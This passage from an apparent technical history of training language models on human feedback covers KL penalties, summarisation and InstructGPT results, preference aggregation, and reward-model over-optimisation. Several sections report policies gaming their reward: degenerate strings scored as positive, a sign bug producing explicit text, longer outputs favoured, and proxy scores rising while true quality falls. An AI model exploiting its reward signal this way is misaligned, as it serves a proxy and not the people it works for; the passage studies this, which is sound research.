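
Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the summary, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the supervised model it started from. Suppose training has made a summary 100 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.05, the value used for the main results, the penalty is 0.23. Making the summary that much more likely is worthwhile only if the reward model scores it more than 0.23 above the alternatives. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the policy's own summaries, and it measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The larger of the two main policies, with 6.7 billion parameters, finished at a KL divergence of 14. Its average penalty was therefore 0.7, which equals the score lead that gives a summary a 67% chance of winning a comparison.

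Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's output, where maximising reward alone would push the policy towards a single kind of summary. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate less.

Ziegler and colleagues had used the same kind of penalty in 2019, and they state what the ideal policy would look like:

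π_best(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The best policy raises or lowers the original model's probabilities according to the reward. With β at 0.05, if one summary scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 7.4. Text that the original model would almost never produce stays rare unless its score is very high. A smaller β gives the reward model more influence, and a β of zero removes all protection against the reward model's mistakes.

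When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The automatic classifier that supplied the reward scored these as very positive. In the same project, a programming mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training still favoured natural language but pushed the model towards the lowest possible score. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned overnight to write only that, in fluent English.

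### Results on Reddit posts and news articles

Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback even more often. In separate ratings, labellers gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries, 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries from a supervised model of the same size.

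Part of this improvement came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. The researchers had limited the task to short summaries partly to measure this effect. Correcting for length lowered the models' win rates against the references by about five points, which left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time.

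Supervised training has weaknesses that may explain why the much larger model lost. It teaches a model to predict each word of the reference summary, so it can penalise a harmless synonym as heavily as an invented fact. It also teaches the model to imitate bad references along with good ones. These references were quick summaries by Reddit users, not professional editors, so beating them is a modest standard. Stiennon and colleagues also could not afford to test whether labellers would have achieved more by spending the same thousands of hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment shows that comparisons produced better summaries than imitating the existing references, but not that comparisons are the best use of a labeller's time.

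The models trained on Reddit posts, two thirds of which were about relationships, could also summarise news without further training. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles were only about half as long as those of a same-sized model trained on reference summaries of news, but their overall ratings were close. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the labellers' taste in Reddit posts.

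### Testing ROUGE against the reward model

The same comparisons provided a direct test of ROUGE. When labellers chose between two summaries from supervised models, the one they preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For two summaries from a model trained on feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The reward model still predicted the labellers' choice 62% of the time. This was lower than the 77% agreement between labellers and researchers, but these pairs were much harder to judge. Researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the most difficult pairs from a single feedback-trained model.

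The drop in ROUGE's accuracy fits what Novikova and colleagues had found three years earlier. Word overlap can help identify a summary that is about the wrong thing, but once nearly all the summaries are competent, the differences that matter to readers have little to do with how many words match the reference.

The reward models detected some of the errors that overlap scores miss. The researchers reversed the roles of the people in reference summaries, which created errors much like the false sentence about the gunman. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time, using the post rather than a reference summary for comparison. On news articles, which it had not been trained on, it matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

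Stiennon and colleagues also tested how well ROUGE works as a target. They drew many summaries from a supervised model, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and asked labellers to compare it with the reference summary. They did the same with their reward models' scores. As they drew more summaries, and so optimised more strongly for each score, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. But a policy trained too hard on an earlier reward model also eventually produced worse summaries.

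Gooding and Mansoor later found that whether a learned score beats a word-overlap formula can depend on which human comparisons it is trained on. They compared automatic scores with experts' ratings of news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. A reward model trained on 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons agreed with the experts more closely than ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L did on all four qualities. But the one trained on comparisons that had divided the labellers did worse than ROUGE-1 on all four.

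### When the reference is worse than the opening sentences

ROUGE also assumes that the reference is a good summary. On the news dataset, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave the references an average of 5.54 out of 7 for overall quality, and gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The opening sentences were about 50% longer than the references, but would still have scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for length.

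The researchers wondered whether their labellers were again rewarding copying for its own sake, as in 2019. In a sample of 143 judgements, they found 20 where a labeller had rated the article's opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary. In 13 of those 20, the reference left out one of the article's key points, and its writer had often assumed that readers had already seen the headline. The researchers generally agreed with the labellers' explanations.

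This also casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis. Labellers in 2019 had preferred the opening sentences of news articles to the reference summaries 89% of the time, and at least some of that preference was probably reasonable. On Reddit, however, the 2019 labellers had preferred the first three sentences of a post to its reference 97% of the time, whereas the labellers trained in 2020 rated such simple extracts poorly. The 2020 team had also removed many of the worst Reddit references, so better training may not explain the whole change.

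On news articles, a model that reproduced every reference summary perfectly would get the highest possible ROUGE score, but people would still like its summaries less than the opening of the article. Stiennon and colleagues therefore chose to train on Reddit posts, where copying a few sentences was not enough to do well.

The researchers hired labellers to apply the researchers' own standard of a good summary. They thought this was acceptable for summaries because people broadly agree on the aim. They wrote that for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, researchers' own labels would probably be the wrong standard, and the people affected by the model should help set it.

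## 2021 to 2022: training assistants on real requests instead of public datasets

Stiennon and colleagues trained their model for one task, summarisation, and could tell labellers what a good summary should do. From 2021 developers applied the same method to general-purpose assistants, which must handle any request, from a cover letter to a story about a frog. Developers couldn't write reference answers for requests users hadn't made yet, so they had to decide which requests to train on and who should judge the replies.

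### An assistant for any text task

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described early work at Anthropic on a general-purpose assistant. Users typed any request, saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers used the same interface to compare models and to collect feedback for training. The assistant was still an ordinary language model. The researchers put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's request, and the model continued in the same style.

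Contractors made about 6,000 choices between models, most of them versions of different sizes. The ratings fitted to these choices rose steadily from 200 million parameters to 13 billion, then barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues thought the contractors, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, could no longer see the difference between the two largest models. Preference ratings can level off because judges can't tell which model is better, much as benchmark scores level off once models answer nearly every question correctly.

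### Where comparisons beat imitation

Askell and colleagues also tested when comparisons teach a model more than good examples do. They used nine datasets containing better and worse answers. On each, they trained one model to imitate the better answers and another to score the better answers higher, then tested how well each model picked out good answers it had not seen.

The result depended on the kind of task. In three of the datasets quality comes in degrees. One was the collection of paired summaries from the 2020 project, and another asked for the most sensible continuation of a described event. Here the models trained on comparisons did far better. In the other six an answer is simply right or wrong, and the two methods did about equally well. For one of these, the researchers took about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests and generated several new versions of each. They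 then trained a model on pairs in which one version passed its tests and the other failed. It was little better at picking working code than a model that had only imitated code that passed. (Both had already read a great deal of Python, which made imitation a strong competitor.)

A model trained by imitation copies weak examples along with good ones, as happened with the Reddit summaries, and keeping only the best examples leaves little data. Comparisons can still make use of a mediocre answer, because the model learns to score it below a better one. This advantage mostly disappears when answers can only pass or fail. The experiment measured only how well models recognise good answers, but Askell and colleagues expected better recognition to lead to better writing once the scores were used as rewards.

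### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 through its API, which let customers send text to the model. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, not to do what customers asked. In one test, when asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, which wrote the story.

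OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked replies and wrote answers to delicate requests. OpenAI favoured those whose flags and rankings agreed with its researchers'.

Training had three stages. First, contractors wrote good replies, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, producing a supervised model. Contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to the same request, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. This was a quick way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. But the pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when these pairs were scattered through the dataset. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together. In the last stage, the supervised model wrote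 replies to customers' requests and learned from the reward model's scores, with the same kind of KL penalty as in the summarisation work.

| Stage | Training requests | Written by contractors | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written replies | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Fitting the reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Contractors wrote most of the requests for the first stage because customers rarely gave plain GPT-3 direct instructions. They based some of these requests on uses people had described when applying for API access. OpenAI then put an early version of InstructGPT on its Playground, a web page for trying out models, and collected what customers typed there. It told them it might train on their requests, and it did not use data from customers' finished products. It kept at most 200 requests per user and tested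 the models on requests from customers who did not appear in the training data.

### What customers asked for

About 57% of these customers' requests were for text generation (45.6%) or brainstorming (11.2%). Only about 18% were for classification or question answering, which are much easier to score automatically.

Public training collections had a different emphasis. T0 and FLAN each combine many existing language datasets with written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, then had labellers compare the results with a common baseline, the supervised model of the same size. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the baseline. The T0 model won 26.8% and the FLAN model 29.8%. When labellers compared InstructGPT directly with the other two, they preferred it 79% of the time to T0 and 78% to FLAN.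 (The Bradley-Terry formula would predict 88% and 87% from the results against the baseline, so a single score per model exaggerates the gap here.)

This is strong evidence that the public datasets were a poor guide to what customers wanted, but weaker evidence for the value of comparisons, because the baseline was not trained on any. It had learned to imitate replies to fewer than 13,000 requests, yet it beat models trained on a million public examples about seven times in ten. Much of InstructGPT's advantage over T0 and FLAN therefore came from training on suitable requests with suitable replies, and comparisons added to it. Ouyang and colleagues also point to the data, explaining that public datasets favour tasks that can be scored automatically and are hard to make as varied as real users' requests.

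InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 was larger. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had carefully chosen examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. The final training of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, so for these requests, feedback improved the model with far less computation than making it bigger would have taken.

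### Did the model only learn its judges' tastes?

The people who judged InstructGPT came from the group that had supplied its training data. The 2019 summarisation project had shown the danger of this, because its labellers had taught the model to copy and then approved of the copying. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired other labellers who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones.

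The researchers also divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of the fifth group 69.6% of the time, so most of what a reward model learned from one set of labellers also applied to the others.

These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely picked up the quirks of particular contractors. They don't show that a wider public would agree, because the new labellers came from the same two suppliers. The contractors were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia, and about three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. Neither group included the customers who had written the requests, so labellers had to guess from the text alone what a customer wanted, and the customer might have chosen differently.

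The requests could have favoured InstructGPT as well, since customers had written them for an earlier version of it. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on requests written for plain GPT-3 and found no significant change. Labellers were also instructed to put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and avoiding harm first in the final tests, so those tests did not just repeat the criterion on which the model had trained.

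### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT on public benchmarks and found that training on human feedback alone had lowered several scores. They call this an "alignment tax", meaning that the model gets better at what its users want but worse at other tasks. They worried that a large loss would encourage developers to use more capable models without this training.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt. The SQuAD and DROP scores measure overlap with a stored answer, and the translation score is BLEU.

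| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning with numbers) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning, the researchers kept training the policy on some of GPT-3's original text. The full objective was:

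average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(text)

The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in the summarisation work. The added part rises when the policy gives more probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's training data, which pushes the policy to keep predicting such text well while it learns to produce responses labellers prefer. Its weight, γ, was 27.8. In a test on the smallest model, raising the KL penalty instead, even to 100 times its usual value, did not restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

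The repaired model did not fully recover, especially on DROP. With a few worked examples in the prompt, however, it matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and came within two points of it on DROP. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from how the models answered. The test program cut off each written answer at the first line break. Bai and colleagues also found that models trained with RLHF produce a narrower range of outputs, which makes rigidly formatted tests harder to interpret.

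The pretraining updates made little difference to labellers' preferences, so labellers comparing replies to customers' requests would hardly have noticed a 20-point fall on SQuAD. Questions about a supplied text made up only 2.6% of requests, but the fall would still have hurt some customers. Benchmarks also showed what had not improved. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, although it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. OpenAI therefore used preference comparisons as its main measure of quality and kept benchmarks to check for damage that those comparisons could miss.

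### Fresh comparisons every week

Most of OpenAI's comparisons used replies from supervised models. Bai and colleagues kept collecting new comparisons as their assistant improved, because comparisons between mediocre replies give a reward model few examples of how an excellent reply differs from a good one. They had crowdworkers compare replies from their latest models, added the new choices to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks.

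Crowdworkers talked with the assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the worse one. Anthropic let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, whereas OpenAI had written detailed instructions. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for less careful checking, although early in the project about 20 people produced some 80% of the data.

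The researchers had crowdworkers talk to two models at once, then calculated a chess-style rating for each version from the workers' choices. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the weekly-updated models, but these also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For a fairer test, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models and another on the same number drawn equally from early, improved and weekly-updated models. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so comparing better replies helped even without more comparisons.

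Replies from the later models were harder to compare. The final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time on replies from the earliest models, 70% on replies from the improved ones and 67% on those from the weekly-updated models. Crowdworkers' ratings of the updated models also differed from what the reward model's scores predicted.

Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF on benchmark scores depended on a model's size. They trained seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and story completion. RLHF badly hurt the small models' scores. The two largest models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and scored about the same as before when it contained some. A similar pattern appeared on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, even though crowdworkers had hardly ever asked for code. The small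 models may have lost ground partly because nearly all the comparisons were between replies from 52-billion-parameter models, which a small model could not have written.

Ouyang and colleagues had seen losses in a much larger model, so size alone does not remove the tax. The two companies used different benchmarks and training procedures, and neither set of experiments shows which difference mattered. Both companies still reported public benchmark results alongside people's preferences.

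### Whose preferences does the model learn?

InstructGPT learned the preferences of a particular group, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. Contractors chose between the model's responses, but researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. The requests came from customers who had joined through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The people who would use those customers' products had no direct say.

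The contractors disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one of them label each comparison, so the data rarely showed which requests they disagreed on. The reward model had to give each reply a single score, even if contractors disagreed about which reply was better.

Suppose 100 labellers compare replies A and B, and 60 mildly prefer A while 40 strongly prefer B. The Bradley-Terry formula fits scores that give A a 60% chance of winning, which puts A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If A is worth 1 point to each of its supporters and B is worth 5 points to each of its supporters, A's total is 60 points and B's is 200. A's fitted lead is still 0.41, and it would be the same if A's supporters had the strong preferences instead.

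Training can turn this modest lead into near certainty. Under the summarisation work's formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.05, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by more than 3,000. If the starting model was equally likely to write either reply, the ideal policy would write B less than once for every 3,000 times it wrote A, although 40% of the labellers strongly preferred B.

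Labellers can report how strong their preferences are. Bai and colleagues collected these ratings but used them only to discard the weakest preferences, and gave all the others equal weight. In the example, if A's 60 supporters had all marked their preference as the weakest possible, this rule would have discarded their choices and B would have won unanimously.

An even split is just as ambiguous. In the 2020 summarisation data, labellers split 11 to 11 between two road-trip summaries that made nearly the same point, so probably nobody cared much which one won. Two replies on a bitterly disputed moral question could also split people 11 to 11, and in both cases the two options would get equal fitted scores.

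### Disagreement as hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat these cases as examples of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or instructions. Anthropic's data contains an obvious example, because some comparisons favour helpfulness and others favour avoiding harm.

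Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if every pair of replies is equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. A reply's Borda count here is its average chance of beating the others. This ranking is not always the one that would benefit people most on average. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Their preferences train the chatbot to mention the grants less often. Most users gain a little, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

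The researchers also built an artificial example to show how large the error can be. Each option has a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its number to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more is worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than any option that people agree on. Yet its Borda count is only 0.5, the same as that of option 0.4. A reward model fitted to the votes would rank the two equally, because people who get nothing from option 0.9 vote against it in nearly every comparison, and the votes of those who love it don't record how much they prefer it.

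When hidden context affects all replies in the same random way, the fitted order matches the order of average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If each person picks what she values more, her choices don't show how much more she values it. Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, so a labeller who understood the system could gain influence by choosing replies she doesn't prefer.

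The proposed method gives each reply a range of scores, described by an average and a spread, instead of a single score. The chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their averages divided by their combined spread. This is close to the more general form of Thurstone's 1927 law, in which some items fluctuate more than others. In the artificial example, the method correctly assigned a wide spread to the options that divided people. A developer could use this to find disputed replies before release, but would still have to decide whose preference should count.

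### How much can users lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far training on pooled comparisons can fall short. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any policy could give users to the average benefit the method's policy gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users might receive only half the average benefit that was possible.

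They assume that people are inconsistent. Someone with a weak preference will sometimes choose the other reply, so the votes give some information about how strong preferences are. In their model, each reply has a value between 0 and 1 for each person, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance of each choice from the difference in value multiplied by a number β. (This β measures how consistently people choose and is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With β at 5, a person has a 62% chance of choosing the preferred reply when the difference is 0.1, 92% when it is 0.5, and 99% when it is 1.

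If 60 of the 100 labellers prefer A by 0.1 and 40 prefer B by 1, A wins only about 38% of the votes, so the fitted score correctly favours B. If the 60 instead prefer A by 0.5, A wins about 56% of the votes and the score favours A, even though B would still give more benefit in total, 40 against 30. This happens because the curve flattens at the top, so doubling a preference from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of a vote only from 92% to 99%.

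For this reason, some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 when β is 5, so users could receive as little as 40% of the possible benefit. This minimum distortion grows roughly as β/2. When β is large, the distortion of RLHF is at least about twice the minimum, even without a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting model. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with β. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

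An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum with or without the limit. Its goal is a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote between their replies, and this policy can divide its probability among several kinds of reply. These results describe worst cases for a single request and don't measure the losses of actual users. They show that the problem comes partly from how developers combine comparisons, and that collecting more of the same data will not remove it. Gölz and colleagues note that the results also apply to leaderboards that fit one Bradley-Terry model to votes from many kinds of users.

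Ouyang and colleagues had suggested training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, and giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. To do either, developers would need to know who made each choice. The PRISM alignment dataset (2024) supplies feedback meant to be representative and to reflect individual differences across cultures. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) applies the idea of distortion to groups of people, since a policy can have a high average benefit and still serve one group badly.

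## 2022 onwards: what happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

During their 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies on an early version of their reward model, some of them deliberately too hard. They varied the KL penalty and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written references. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores from the reward model went with lower approval from labellers. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 for the larger of the project's main policies.

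Researchers call this over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy score up after the quality it stands for has stopped rising or begun to fall. Ordinary tests of a reward model give little warning of it. When labellers made small improvements to summaries, the project's larger final reward model scored the improved version higher 83% of the time, and other people preferred it 84% of the time. But those summaries resembled the ones in the training comparisons, so the test doesn't show how well the model scores the unfamiliar summaries that a heavily trained policy writes.

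### How search finds a reward model's errors

As the Atari experiments had shown, a search for high scores favours outputs that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an unrelated error, and both vary around zero in a normal distribution. Among outputs with score s, the average true quality is:

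s × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

Here V_quality and V_error are the variances of the quality and the error. If they are equal, outputs that score 4 have an average quality of 2, so only half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. But quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error can't explain why labellers' approval fell.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the outputs change. If the longer answer was nearly always the better one in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so long after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind, on outputs unlike the training data, caused most of the decline they measured. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

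### How far best-of-n sampling moves a policy

The simplest way to optimise for a reward model requires no further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs for the same request and keeps the one with the highest score. The selection produces a new distribution of outputs, whose KL divergence from the original policy has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This formula comes from ranking all the policy's possible outputs by score, with u as the share that score below a given output. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws is n × u^(n−1) times as likely as a single draw to land near u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the best-of-n outputs, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For these outputs, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This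 is exact if no outputs tie and an upper limit if some do.

With natural logarithms, n = 16 gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84, and n = 1,000 gives 6.91 − 1.00, or 5.91. Drawing about sixty times as many outputs moves the distribution only about three times as far.

### A large reward model in place of labellers

Measuring the whole curve with people would require a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues simulated the judgements with a reward model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy for a proxy's score and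 checked the results with the gold model.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100, a muddled description of a tornado, scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored well on both, so results for a single question can be erratic. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell.

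Gao and colleagues describe these curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The gold score measures improvement over the starting policy, which scores zero on average. The researchers scaled the score to have a variance of 1. The coefficient a describes the initial gain from optimisation, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors erode that gain. Both depend on the reward model, its training data and the method of optimisation, so their values differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

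The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. As an illustration, let a be 1 and b be 0.25:

| Outputs drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
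| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen draws already provide 90% of the possible gain here, and drawing 60,000 gives a worse result than drawing 16.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a − b × log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gold score there is b × d. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the peak is at a d of about 4.48, where the KL divergence is about 20 and the gold score is about 1.79. The score returns to zero at a KL divergence of about 148.

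The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The researchers also couldn't find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which is the only score a developer can see during training.

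For the same improvement, reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning can change the policy in many ways that have little effect on the reward, whereas best-of-n only selects among outputs the original policy produces. A KL divergence of 10 may therefore be well past the peak for best-of-n but well before it for reinforcement learning.

### What moves the peak

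Larger reward models were more robust. For reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly constant across sizes while b fell steadily as the reward model grew. Because b appears in an exponent, even a small fall in it has a large effect. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106 and raise its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Stiennon and colleagues, using human labellers, had found that each doubling of the number of comparisons raised their reward models' accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about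 1.8.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. It started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The most surprising result was that policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score with or without the KL penalty, which developers had added partly to prevent over-optimisation. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, with no measurable gain in the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

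The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that labellers would notice, and its labels contain no random mistakes. The set-up also can't detect a second possible source of over-optimisation, which is people approving of something bad. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with real labellers, so it is not an artefact of simulation, but the exact formulas are based on simulated judgements.

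### Direct preference optimisation

Doing without a reward model might avoid the problems caused by optimising one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, usually called DPO, that trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It needs no reinforcement learning and, with almost no tuning, performed as well as or better than existing methods.

DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Solving that formula for the reward gives:

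r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels out when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the policy and its starting model:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_chosen|x) / π_SFT(y_chosen|x)] − β log[π(y_rejected|x) / π_SFT(y_rejected|x)])

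Training lowers this loss by raising the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The difference inside σ is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, so the policy implies only a 53% chance that the labeller would make this choice. To imply a 73% chance, training would have to multiply the starting odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β at 0.5, a factor of 7.4 would be enough, so a small β lets the policy move much further from its starting point.

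The policy now also serves as the reward model, with β log[π/π_SFT] as its implied reward, and over-optimisation remains possible. The 2023 paper had raised the possibility that a slight decline in one of its results was an example. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use differently shaped loss functions. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

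With all three methods, win rates rose and then declined as β fell and the models moved further from the start. With a loose limit, models usually did best after seeing only a quarter of the comparisons and got worse as they trained on the rest. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the problem, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these curves well, although a simple quadratic in d did about as well.

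Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the comparisons determine. Suppose one labeller prefers the first of three possible responses to the second, and another prefers the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when the two responses are treated equally. A policy that writes each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that always writes the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets leave many such gaps because they cover a tiny share of possible responses. Reinforcement learning scores the policy's new responses during training, though sometimes wrongly, whereas standard DPO doesn't score them at all.

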